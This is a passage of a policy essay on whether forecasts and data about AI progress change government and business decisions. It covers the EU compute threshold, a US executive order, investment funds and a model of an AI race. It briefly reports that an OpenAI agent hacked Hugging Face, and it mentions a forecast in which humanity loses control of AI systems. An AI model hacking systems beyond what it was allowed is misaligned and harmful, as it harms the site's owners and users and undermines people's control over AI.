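The work had some effect. Erben and colleagues wrote their study for the research centre's pool of outside experts, and the European Commission (2025) says this pool "informed" its guidelines for developers of general-purpose models. This is an official statement of instrumental use, but the Commission organised the pool itself and doesn't say which parts of the guidelines would have been different without it.

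The compute threshold proved harder to change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from early 2026 that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, even though experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months.

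This case fits Carol Weiss's conditions for instrumental use better than most in AI policy. The Commission's own research centre had arranged the study, the question was narrow and numerical, the Commission had the legal power to act, and the study's answer was clear. Even so, by the time of Bertuzzi's report, the evidence had led to a review but not to a new number.

It is also doubtful that the recommended threshold of 10²⁶ would have made AI safer. According to Kaplan, some Claude models advanced the frontier with less compute than that. If the Commission had promptly raised the threshold, those models would not have been presumed to pose systemic risk, unless officials had designated them individually. They also fall below California's threshold.

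Erben and colleagues had warned that more efficient algorithms might force regulators to lower the threshold, but in 2025 they judged that compute was still growing faster than efficiency. They added that they would probably have recommended something else a year earlier. Their advice was reasonable given what outsiders could know. The episode is a real version of the example in which Epoch's count of developers leads a ministry to raise a threshold. A sound estimate and a responsive official could together have removed the wrong models from a law. The delay also had a drawback, since a small team that must watch many harmless models has less time for the dangerous ones.

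### Scenarios for the whole of government

The UK government has used trend information to help officials think about AI, without basing a particular rule on it. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures for officials to test their policies against. In one, "Slow Burn", AI progress slows and AI is less disruptive than expected. In another, "Transformation Economy", progress continues at the current pace and AI displaces workers widely, while much of the profit goes overseas. In a third, "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at almost all mental tasks, and developers neglect safety as they race each other.

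The office first built such scenarios in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. It chose five major uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and how far countries would cooperate, and defined two extreme outcomes for each. This gave 32 combinations. The office discarded those that made no sense, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

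The office deliberately assigns no probabilities to the scenarios, so officials can't use them in the value-of-information formula to calculate a policy's value. But officials can still use the scenarios to spot a plan that works in only one future. For example, a retraining scheme for a few thousand office workers might work in "Slow Burn" but fail in "Transformation Economy".

The new edition clearly draws on trend data. It cites METR and Epoch for the finding that the 50% time horizon of leading models rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, and it cites the International AI Safety Report on what AI can now do. It also notes that METR's measure covers particular tasks and doesn't imply that models can work as independently on other tasks, a caution newspapers often leave out.

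The government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, writes that officials have used the scenarios across government to stress-test policies. That is a credible report of conceptual use, but the office's account of that use doesn't name a policy that a department changed as a result. The office labels the document "not a statement of policy" but concludes in it that AI could cause serious and potentially existential harm unless governments intervene, which is a stronger statement than many officials would have accepted a few years earlier.

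The office built the first set in 2023, published it in April 2025 and had replaced it by June 2026. For the new set, it rewrote all of the evidence but kept broadly the same list of uncertainties, splitting one into two. This fits Weiss's view of how research reaches government, because the measurements went out of date within three years but the questions they had helped officials ask remained useful.

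### Briefings, and a vice president who read a forecast

Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) lists much more contact with governments than the 2023 report did. Epoch briefed members of the US Congress at an Aspen Institute conference, and separately briefed congressional staff and the UK's AI directorate. It also consulted for the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office, which evaluate or regulate AI models and can quickly use a good estimate.

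The report quotes praise from people who use Epoch's work, but none of them credits Epoch with a law, a budget or a regulation. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI says all camps in Washington trust Epoch because they don't suspect it of "motivated reasoning". Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, a German think tank, says Epoch's data on computing clusters supported a report on Germany's AI strategy, which "informed conversations with senior policymakers".

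Epoch was raising money at the time and presumably chose its strongest testimonials, so it had good reason to include any example of a law changed by its work. The lack of one is only weak evidence that no such change happened, because officials often can't discuss how they reached a decision. Most of the people quoted also work at think tanks, research groups and companies. If Epoch influences governments mainly through them, it may not know which decisions its data informed.

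The best-known example of AI forecasting reaching the top of government is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI companies might automate their own research and how humanity might lose control of the resulting AI systems. In May 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Epoch lists the scenario's forecast of AI progress among notable works that cite Epoch's data.

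The forecast reached an unusually powerful reader, so the first three steps in the theory of impact went unusually well. But when Douthat asked whether the US government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. This was close to what Vance already believed. In February, at a summit in Paris, he had said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". In July, the administration published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*.

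Vance's remarks are good evidence that *AI 2027* made him think, and he may have come to take the risk more seriously. But there is no sign that the scenario changed any decision that year. It also describes a contest between the US and China, so a reader who already worried about China could easily see it as a reason to move faster.

### What ChatGPT changed

Much larger changes followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, by Sophia Hatz and colleagues, reports surveys of 524 officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. Across all parties, support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%.

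Other measures of political attention rose too. Hatz and colleagues report that members of Congress proposed 181 AI-related bills in 2023, up from 88 in 2022. State legislators introduced 191, an increase of 440%, and enacted 14. Understanding AI wrote in late 2023 that hardly anyone in Washington had taken the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously a year earlier.

Hatz and colleagues surveyed different officials in each wave, so they couldn't track whether any individual changed their mind. They also note that other things happened that year besides ChatGPT's release. But it is hard to think of a report or briefing from that period that could have reached local politicians across the country.

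Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change in officials' support for any specific policy, such as stronger antitrust rules, a tax on robots or safety requirements for AI systems. They also found no statistically significant change in what officials expected AI to do to jobs, surveillance or democracy, although the share who thought AI's overall effect by 2100 would be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Each official saw only five of the 15 questions about specific policies, so the survey could have missed modest changes in support. Still, the results suggest that officials became more convinced that the government should act on AI, but not much more certain about which policies it should adopt.

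Across the two surveys, 52% of respondents said they did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% said they did. A shock can evidently make officials want information they would have ignored a year earlier.

### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon described this pattern in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of how the US government took up some issues and ignored others. He thought three processes ran largely independently. In the first, people come to see some condition as a problem. In the second, specialists develop and argue over proposals, often for years before anyone in power is interested. The third is politics, including elections, changes of administration and the public mood. A policy window opens when the three come together, and it usually closes soon afterwards.

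Conditions become problems in several ways, including through indicators, which are regular measurements such as disease rates or, in this case, time horizons, and through what Kingdon called focusing events, such as a crisis or a disaster. Kingdon observed that officials often don't act on indicators until an event prompts them to. Events also tend not to be enough on their own, and have the most effect when they confirm a concern people already had.

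Even if shocks determine when governments act on AI, earlier work on trends could still influence what they do. If it does, we would expect governments to respond to a shock by adopting something that specialists had already prepared. If sceptics are right that the earlier work makes no difference, we would expect governments to improvise.

Europe's response to ChatGPT suggests that governments can legislate on AI sooner after a major event if they have already started work on a bill. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission proposed its AI law in 2021, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, later added a chapter on general-purpose models. When ChatGPT made such models a political issue, European legislators were already working on a bill that could cover them, and they reached agreement about a year later. The US Congress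 had no comparable bill under way, and it responded with many proposals but no comprehensive law.

The EU benefited from this preparation again in the summer of 2026. Stan reports that an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, only days before the Commission gained the power to demand access to frontier models. Legislators had set that date two years earlier, so the Commission didn't need to ask for the power after the incident. A government that started drafting a law in July 2026 would not have had this power in time. The Commission may still not use it well, especially with 36 staff.

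### Mythos and the American order

The next large shock was Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking ability had led Anthropic to restrict access. On June 2, 2026, eight weeks after the company announced the model, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for the hacking abilities of AI models and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

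The National Security Agency (NSA) then determines which models meet the threshold, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* adds that the agencies must set up a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity, and a voluntary framework that gives the government access to such models before release. eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* reports that developers can also work with the government to choose trusted partners, which get early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

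The timing and content of the order strongly suggest that Mythos Preview influenced it. The same president had revoked Biden's reporting rules on his first day in office, and the administration had put growth ahead of regulation, so its turn to vetting models needs an explanation. It also chose to test the ability that had caused alarm in April, though it could have chosen others. However, eWeek reports that the order followed months of debate inside the administration. Some of that debate may have begun before the announcement, so Mythos Preview may have settled an argument that was already going on.

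The information that mattered was apparently Anthropic's announcement about one model, Mythos Preview, rather than a trend. Epoch's comparison of the model with the earlier trend came out nine days after Trump signed the order, too late to inform it. British ministers didn't have to take Anthropic's word for what the model could do, because the UK AI Security Institute had run its own tests.

The order did adopt an older idea. Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark had proposed in 2021 that governments should measure AI themselves, and by 2024 the US and UK governments had both tested unreleased models under voluntary agreements. There is no evidence that anyone in the White House had read the 2021 paper, but by 2026 testing before release was a familiar proposal, and there were staff with experience of doing it. Testing also suited the problem better than a compute threshold, which would have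 measured how much computing power a company used to train a model rather than whether the model could hack into a power station.

Measurement is therefore more secure in US policy than it was before the order. But the tests are classified, so outside researchers can't check whether they measure the right abilities, and the government needs skilled people to run them. The order also deals with the Tech Force, a federal programme launched in December 2025 that had been recruiting cybersecurity specialists. Washington Technology reported that the programme had so far hired only ten employees.

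### The cryptography warning

In December 2026, officials acted on information about AI before the public had heard it. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, according to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), published on December 5. On December 2, the NSA had urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to newer standards, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). The US also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

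This is the clearest instrumental use of information about AI in any of these cases. After the private warning, the NSA gave specific advice that dealt directly with the weakness. The agency had already wanted networks to switch, so the warning probably only sped up the move, but speed is most of what matters with a weakness of this kind.

The NSA could respond so quickly because the replacement already existed. The US standards agency NIST had published the first of the new standards in August 2024, after a public competition that began in 2016. NIST started the competition because cryptographers expected that quantum computers could eventually break the older methods. In 2022, the NSA had given national security networks a timetable for switching. When AI models found weaknesses in some of the older methods, officials only had to speed up a plan they had made because of the forecast about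 quantum computers.

That is the strongest support for the view that earlier information determines what is ready when a shock comes. The forecast about quantum computers was uncertain, and for years the problem must have seemed distant to many network managers. The forecast was valuable because a government agency had turned it into a tested standard with a timetable. A chart of steady progress in quantum computers would have been little use to the NSA in December 2026 if nobody had built the replacement.

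### Which view the cases support

The sceptic is largely right about timing. The quickest and clearest decisions followed events, while no one can trace a decision to the scenarios, briefings or forecasts. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because gradual influence has no date to point to. If Weiss was right that officials may take five or ten years to respond to accumulated evidence, most of the effect of an organisation founded in 2022 would not be visible yet. METR's chart might also have slowly convinced someone who then pushed for the June order when Mythos Preview gave them the chance, and outsiders would see only the effect of Mythos Preview.

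The reply is largely right about content, since governments repeatedly drew on an existing bill, testing programme or standard. But this only partly defends trend information, because specialists had prepared the proposals and the measurements played a supporting role, such as giving legislators a rough idea of where to set a compute threshold. An organisation that publishes data but no proposals depends on someone else having a good one ready.

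To inform the next order like the one in June, Epoch would also need to nearly finish its comparison with the trend before the event, so that it could add the new model's scores and send officials the result within days.

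## What do businesses do with information about AI trends?

Businesses can change how AI develops through ordinary decisions about what to release, fund, build, insure or buy, while a government usually needs a new law or order. Many businesses pay for information about AI, so they presumably expect to use it. But they make these decisions in their own interests, and a decision that earns a company more money may make AI safer, more dangerous or neither.

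| Audience | A choice that affects safety | What better information would encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies | When to release a model, and with which safeguards | Earlier testing if a dangerous ability looks close, but a quicker release if a rival does |
| Investors | Which companies get money | More money for AI if progress looks fast and profitable, less if returns look poor |
| Chip suppliers and utilities | Whom to sell chips to, and where to add power | Fewer shortages, and so faster AI development |
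| Insurers | Which AI risks to cover, and at what price | Cheaper cover for careful customers, if the information includes actual losses |
| Firms that use AI | What to hand over to AI, and how quickly to fix software flaws | Wider adoption, but also faster security work |

### What Epoch's clients bought

Epoch AI's *Funders* page gives some idea of what businesses want to know. It names clients and briefly describes the work they commissioned, though it may leave out jobs worth less than $30,000. Epoch AI (2026) counts 13 commissioned research projects and consultations in 2025.

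Google DeepMind commissioned *AI in 2030*, a report that extended current trends in compute, power and training data to 2030 and concluded that developers could probably overcome the obstacles to sustaining them. It then estimated what this would mean for software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction. The report could prompt a company's safety team to prepare for much more capable models and its finance team to buy more chips.

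The company also commissioned the joint "Rosetta Stone" paper on combining benchmarks, which led to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Of the company's commissions, this one has the clearest use in safety. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, told Epoch AI that the company applies the paper's method to its internal models, and that this "supports a wide variety of decision-making". Shah's colleagues were also extending the method to forecast dangerous abilities. Shah thought the extension looked promising but was not yet sure the company would use it.

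The formula behind the index shows why such a forecast could help. Suppose a model is four points below the difficulty of a test for a dangerous ability, and a is 1. The model will score about 2%. A successor three points more capable will score 27%, and another two points would raise the score to 73%. A company that watches only the test scores will notice the danger late, but if it can predict how capable its next model will be, it could prepare safeguards while the current model is still failing the test.

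Companies prepare for more capable models by writing capability scaling policies, which commit them to particular safeguards once their models reach particular abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute says that it has informed companies' policies, but that the details are confidential. If so, forecasts have reached the people who decide when safeguards apply. Outsiders can't check whether the forecasts made the policies stricter or looser, or changed them at all.

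Other commissions have less to do with safety. Google DeepMind and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, paid Epoch to evaluate the mathematical abilities of Gemini Deep Think and Grok 4. A company can use an independent score to understand its model or advertise it. OpenAI commissioned a harder tier of FrontierMath, a set of 50 research-level problems. A difficult benchmark shows the public how far AI has come, and developers can also use it to find where their models need to improve.

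The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, worked with Epoch AI on a report about the power that AI training will need. Epoch AI expects the report to help utilities and technology companies plan for AI's impact on electric grids. A utility that underestimates demand will delay new data centres and so slow AI down. With a better forecast, it can build enough capacity in time. Its other customers then avoid both shortages and bills for unneeded power plants, but the better forecast probably also speeds up AI slightly.

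Epoch AI's *Work with our experts* page offers businesses market forecasts and answers to their questions within 24 hours. Sequoia Capital's global equities arm bought research on trends in scaling up reinforcement learning, and an AI lab at the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates bought consultations. Neither client has said publicly what it did with the advice, but investors buy this kind of research mainly to make better investments.

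Epoch says it avoids subsidising its clients by charging at least as much as industry consultants, and that it spends any profit on its mission, mainly on public research. An investor's fee could therefore help pay for data that a regulator later uses. This is a reasonable argument for taking the work, but the safety benefit then depends on the regulator rather than on the investor becoming more careful.

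### Do firms act on what they learn?

Experiments show that information can change what firms do, even when it is free and easy to find. *Inflation Expectations and Firm Decisions* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ropele, 2020) used a regular survey of Italian firms in which a randomly chosen group was repeatedly given the latest inflation figure and the others were not. The information changed firms' expectations. When it led them to expect higher inflation, firms on average raised their prices, sought more credit, and reduced their workforce and capital.

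Any of the firms could have looked up the inflation rate. The figure apparently influenced them because someone showed it to them while they were thinking about their plans. Economic conditions can also change the size and even the direction of a firm's response. When the central bank had no room to cut interest rates further, firms that expected higher inflation raised prices by more and no longer cut jobs.

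In *The Effect of Macroeconomic Uncertainty on Firm Decisions*, Kumar, Gorodnichenko and Coibion (2023) gave randomly chosen firms in New Zealand different information about future economic growth to test the effect of uncertainty itself, and surveyed them again six months later. Firms that had become more uncertain cut employment and investment, and were less likely to invest in new technology. If firms respond to uncertainty about AI the same way, a forecast could lead them to invest more by narrowing the range of outcomes they consider plausible, even if it doesn't improve the average outcome they expect.

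*Beliefs about Bots* (2025) used an experiment to test how employers in the tax profession responded to learning how far AI could automate the work of several occupations. The information raised their plans to adopt AI by 9.4 percentage points. It had no detectable effect on the shares of staff they planned to hire or fire, or on whether they posted a vacancy between April and August 2025.

The employers may have needed more time, since a firm can decide in an afternoon to try a new tool but may not change its hiring until somebody leaves. Or they may not have been serious about the plans they stated. Either way, a survey of intentions alone would have exaggerated how much the employers changed.

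None of these experiments measured a safety decision, such as whether to test an AI agent before giving it access to customers' records. They show that information can change a firm's prices, investment and plans to adopt technology, which directly affect profit. Safety decisions often have no such direct effect, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company.

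### Insurers and firms that use AI

Insurers might seem like an exception, because they lose money when their customers cause harm. A well-informed insurer could give every customer a reason to be careful by charging less to firms that test their AI systems and refusing to cover firms that don't.

So far, some large insurers have preferred to avoid the risk. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related liabilities from policies (*Insurers retreat from AI cover as risk of multibillion-dollar claims mounts*). AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

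An exclusion can make a customer more careful, because the customer has to pay for any damage. But it also removes the insurer's reason to check what the customer is doing. And a small firm that could never pay for a large accident may not change its behaviour.

To price AI coverage, insurers most need to know how often AI systems cause losses, how large the losses are, and how many customers might suffer them at once. Measurements of AI progress don't provide this information. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. It expects to pay $100 million. If the failures are independent, it will rarely pay more than $130 million. But if all the customers use the same AI model and it fails for all of them together, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing that year and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. The expected payout is still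 $100 million, but a $10 billion payout could bankrupt the insurer. A chart of rising time horizons doesn't show whether customers are likely to suffer losses together. A record of incidents, and of which customers depend on which models, would help much more.

Large companies have started to acknowledge AI risks. The Conference Board, a business research group, found in *AI Risk Disclosures in the S&P 500* (2025) that 72% of the large US companies in that index disclosed a material AI risk in their annual filings, up from 12% in 2023. Harm to reputation was the most common concern. Investors can sue a company for concealing a risk, so companies have a legal reason to disclose. The filings are therefore good evidence that companies have noticed AI risks, but weak evidence that they have reduced them.

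For firms that only use AI, trend information probably does the most good in security. A company that learns that AI models can exploit known software flaws has a strong interest in fixing its own flaws sooner, which also protects its customers. Its interest in security is largely the same as the public's. Information about what AI can do at work has a less certain effect, because it may persuade a company to give AI systems more responsibility before anyone there knows how to supervise them.

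### Does it bring in money to build AI sooner?

The main objection to informing businesses is that the information may speed up AI development. In an online debate about AI timelines, one participant asked why people who worry about AI would try to convince the public that it is coming soon. An investor who expects rapid progress, but not danger, will probably rush to invest in AI companies. That would leave less time to prepare for the danger.

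The corresponding author of a paper on timelines replied that they had worried about this before publishing, but that it had not happened. They hadn't noticed the chipmaker Nvidia's share price jump when the paper came out. In their experience, few people sincerely believed in short timelines without finding them frightening. Venture capitalists who read the forecast as a revenue prediction mostly wanted to fund startups that build products on existing models, because their firms were too small to invest in the leading developers.

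The share price is weak evidence. If a paper raised the value of a $3 trillion company by 0.1%, or $3 billion, nobody could detect the change in a share price that often moves by 2% in a day. Investors might also respond over several months, as journalists and analysts repeat the finding, and some of the new money might go to private companies, which have no daily share price. The lack of a jump therefore rules out only a large, immediate effect on one company. The author also acknowledged that such effects are hard to judge and that the people who contacted them were not a typical sample.

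A rough way to estimate the effect is to multiply three quantities:

extra money for AI = money the readers control × share they move because of the information × share that nobody else would have supplied

Suppose, as an invented example, that a report persuades investors who control $10 billion to move 5% of it into AI development, and that other investors would have supplied 80% of that money anyway. The report then adds $100 million. How much difference that makes depends heavily on the date. At the rate Anthropic was spending in the summer of 2026, $100 million would have paid for about one day of its computing and infrastructure. In 2023, it would have covered nearly a quarter of the company's spending for the year.

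The objection was therefore stronger a few years ago, when AI companies had much less money and fewer investors expected rapid progress. It still applies, because today's readers may control far more than $10 billion, and a small developer can still depend on one investor.

Information can also drive investors away. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, traders grew worried about how much companies were spending on AI infrastructure without clear returns. Shares in some memory-chip companies fell by 30%, and the semiconductor sector had its worst month since 2002. Publishing evidence that AI is becoming more capable, along with evidence that it fails at real work, gives investors reasons both to buy and to sell. But investors who are already enthusiastic may pay more attention to the evidence of growing capability.

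### An essay that became a hedge fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is the best-known case of AI trends guiding investment. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the 165-page essay in June 2024. He extended the trend in AI abilities to argue that artificial general intelligence could arrive far sooner than most people expected, and that governments and investors had to recognise this. Investors, policymakers and national security officials shared the essay urgently, according to a *Fortune* profile of Aschenbrenner (Goldman, 2025). Jaime Sevilla disagrees with the essay's perspective but has said that it relies heavily on Epoch's work.

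Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund with the same name as the essay. Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*, reports that backers including Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, provided roughly $225 million. The fund mostly bought shares in companies that supply AI developers, on the theory that electricity and computing capacity would be the bottlenecks. Goldman (2026), in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*, put its US holdings at about $5.5 billion in early 2026. The largest holding was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells.

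When someone buys a company's existing shares, the money goes to the previous owner, not to the company. The purchase can still help the company grow, since a higher share price makes it easier to raise money by selling new shares. The fund also influenced other investors. According to The Free Press, people studied its regulatory filings to copy its investments.

One episode suggests that Aschenbrenner's knowledge of AI trends kept at least one large investor from selling AI shares. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that it had reportedly developed with limited funding, and many investors sold AI shares. Aschenbrenner's fund had been following DeepSeek, judged that the market was overreacting, and bought. Graham Duncan, who invested in the fund and advised it, told Goldman that a major technology fund reportedly held back from selling after one of its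 analysts said, "Leopold says it's fine." The story is secondhand, and Duncan had an interest in making Aschenbrenner look good.

The fund then grew rapidly, partly on borrowed money. Roytburg puts its peak at $45 billion, while Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, citing the Financial Times, says only that it managed more than $20 billion. It had reportedly borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. At three to one, a 17% fall in the value of a fund's holdings wipes out about two-thirds of its own money.

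When AI infrastructure shares fell in July 2026, banks demanded more collateral. The fund had to sell most of its public shares to the investment firm Citadel, at more than 10% below the market price. It lost 67% that month but was still up 80% for the year. Stanciuc blames the fund's borrowing and lack of diversification, not its view of AI. Even an investor who forecasts AI progress accurately can borrow too much or misjudge when other investors will sell.

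The fund kept financing AI after the collapse. Stanciuc reports that it made a new $400 million bet within about a week. By November 2026 it managed more than $10 billion, mostly in private investments, and was considering borrowing again, according to Hedgeweek. Its estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic is the investment most likely to have funded AI development directly. Even if Anthropic had received the full $5 billion as new money, it would have covered about six weeks of the company's recent spending on computing and infrastructure. The true effect was probably smaller, because the fund probably paid less than the stake is now worth, and other investors might have paid the same amount if it hadn't.

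Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher and friend of Aschenbrenner, defended the fund to Goldman as a "theory of change", because an investor who backs a forecast with money gains credibility in finance. This might help if Aschenbrenner used that credibility to argue for safety. His essay called for AI companies to take security more seriously, and some safety researchers saw value in spreading its predictions.

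Others felt betrayed. A former OpenAI governance researcher told Goldman that some people who worry about existential risk "basically think he sold out". A former strategist in the effective altruism movement, which funds much AI safety work, argued that a fund of this size was "meaningfully providing capital". Critics also said that the essay encouraged a race with China. Douglas's defence and the strategist's complaint can both be right, because the fund may have made investors take powerful AI more seriously and also made it cheaper to build. Nobody has shown that the fund made any investor more cautious.

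### Mechanize

People who produce information about AI trends can also use their experience to speed up AI. In April 2025, former Epoch staff announced Mechanize, a startup that creates simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data. Its stated goal was to enable "the full automation of the economy". At Epoch, the founders had gained experience in finding out what AI systems could not yet do, which is useful to a company that wants to remove those limits.

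Some people in the AI safety community complained that Epoch, which they had thought of as safety-focused, had helped to train people who would now accelerate AI. One asked whether donors had paid for research believing that Epoch shared their concerns, and whether it should return any unspent money if its views had changed. Critics also took Epoch's public good wishes to the founders as an endorsement.

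Defenders replied that Epoch studied AI's trajectory and had never promised to slow it down. They also said the founders had been open about expecting large benefits from automation and finding the usual arguments for an AI catastrophe unconvincing. Epoch's biggest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), does not seem to have lost confidence. It gave Epoch $8.5 million in the month Mechanize launched and another $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch AI.

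Epoch AI answered that it is not a company incubator, that its staff hold very different beliefs about AI, and that it is natural for some to leave and act on them. When former staff want to make money from work they did at Epoch, it may negotiate a fair price. Sevilla wrote in public posts that they had become more sceptical of AI risk over time and on balance supported faster development so that people could benefit sooner, but put the chance that AI turns out badly for humanity at 15%. They stressed that these views were personal.

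This answers the charge that Epoch broke a promise, but it leaves a problem for the theory of impact. Mechanize's founders knew the trends better than almost any official or investor will, and they still decided to speed AI up. More data would probably not have changed their minds, because they disagreed with their critics about how dangerous AI is and how much people would lose by waiting. A business that reads the same data will also act on its existing view of those questions, and it usually has a financial reason to prefer an optimistic view.

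### FrontierMath and Epoch's own interests

Epoch faced a different complaint over FrontierMath. It published the benchmark in November 2024 but didn't publicly acknowledge that OpenAI had funded it until December, when OpenAI announced a model's score on the test. Epoch had told only the mathematicians who asked about the funding. Some contributors might have refused to help if they had known they were writing problems for an AI company.

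OpenAI was also the only AI company with access to the benchmark. A company that can see the questions could, in principle, train its model on them or choose methods that suit them. That possibility makes OpenAI's scores somewhat less credible, even without proof that it did either. Epoch AI acknowledged that the arrangement had "diminished confidence" in FrontierMath results for OpenAI's models, and called its failure to tell all the contributors about it a mistake. It promised to name a benchmark's funders to contributors and the public from the start, to keep ownership of future benchmarks, and to offer AI companies equal access to them.

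Epoch continued to work with OpenAI, which in 2026 paid for an audit of FrontierMath's data and for work on checking answers to a new set of open problems. Epoch now lists these jobs on its *Funders* page, where it says it cares about having full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It also acknowledges there that many of its projects may advance AI, but says it chooses projects whose primary purpose is to improve public understanding. Epoch's intentions matter less to the objection that its work accelerates AI, because a hard benchmark is just as useful to a developer whatever its creators intended.

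The same page lists a $200,000 grant from Aschenbrenner in January 2025 for a pilot benchmark. Epoch also discloses there that it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, reasoning that gains on them would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. Epoch therefore gains financially when investors respond to its charts by buying AI stocks, though the incentive is probably small because the shares are part of a diversified portfolio.

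## Can better information make a race more dangerous?

An investor who buys AI shares after seeing a chart of rapid AI progress is trying to make money, so we shouldn't be surprised if the purchase doesn't make AI safer. More worryingly, accurate information could raise the risk of a disaster even if everyone who receives it wants to avoid one and reasons correctly. Good's proof that free information can't hurt on average doesn't rule this out, because it covers one person deciding alone, who can always ignore what they learn.

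Ignoring the information doesn't remove the danger if rivals expect a company to act on it. Suppose a company learns that its competitor is only a few weeks behind. It could promise to keep working as carefully as before, but the competitor would have little reason to believe this and would plan as if the company were going to rush. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026), which credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the general point, shows that adding a well-informed AI system to a conflict can leave the defender worse off. The defender would do better if the system stayed silent, but nobody can rely on its silence if it has a reason to speak once it knows the facts.

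The simplest case, from Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), concerns people who want to insure each other. In an invented example, one farmer harvests 100 tonnes of corn in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, while a neighbour's harvests are the reverse. Wet and dry years are equally likely. If the farmers agree in advance to split the harvest, each gets 50 tonnes whatever the weather.

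If a perfect forecast comes out before they sign, the farmer who is about to have a good year no longer has a reason to share, so one farmer gets 100 tonnes and the other gets nothing. The total harvest is the same, but both farmers faced a risk they could have avoided. If the benefit of corn to a farmer grows with the square root of the amount, an even chance of 100 tonnes or nothing is only as good as 25 tonnes for certain. Each farmer would therefore give up as much as 25 tonnes to keep the forecast secret until they had signed.

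Hirshleifer concluded that a community of such people would pay a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal the answer before they traded. The news does no such harm if they have already traded when it arrives. If they can use it to produce more, for example by planting a crop that suits the weather, the gain may outweigh the harm.

Companies or countries that don't know who will build the most powerful AI systems have a reason to agree now to share the benefits. Once a chart shows who is ahead, the leader could have less to gain from such a deal.

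### A model of a race to build AI

Information can also make the race itself more dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI system. The model has five main variables:

- **n** is the number of teams.
- **c** is a team's capability, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ.
- **s** is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
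- **µ** sets how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Giving up all safety adds only 1 to a team's score, so a weak team can rarely catch a strong one if µ is large.
- **e** is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The teams are assumed to be in a Nash equilibrium, which means each team chooses the level of safety, s, that is best for it given what the others choose.

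The teams' choices depend on what they know. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose the same level of safety. Lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case lowering safety only makes its own AI more dangerous by ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

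If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams therefore take more risk than stronger ones.

If every team knows every capability, the only capability difference that matters is the gap Δ between the top two teams. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its payoff would be about s − Δ if it won this way and (1 − e)s if it let the leader win, so it stays out of the race if s is no more than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, the highest safety level that keeps the runner-up out.

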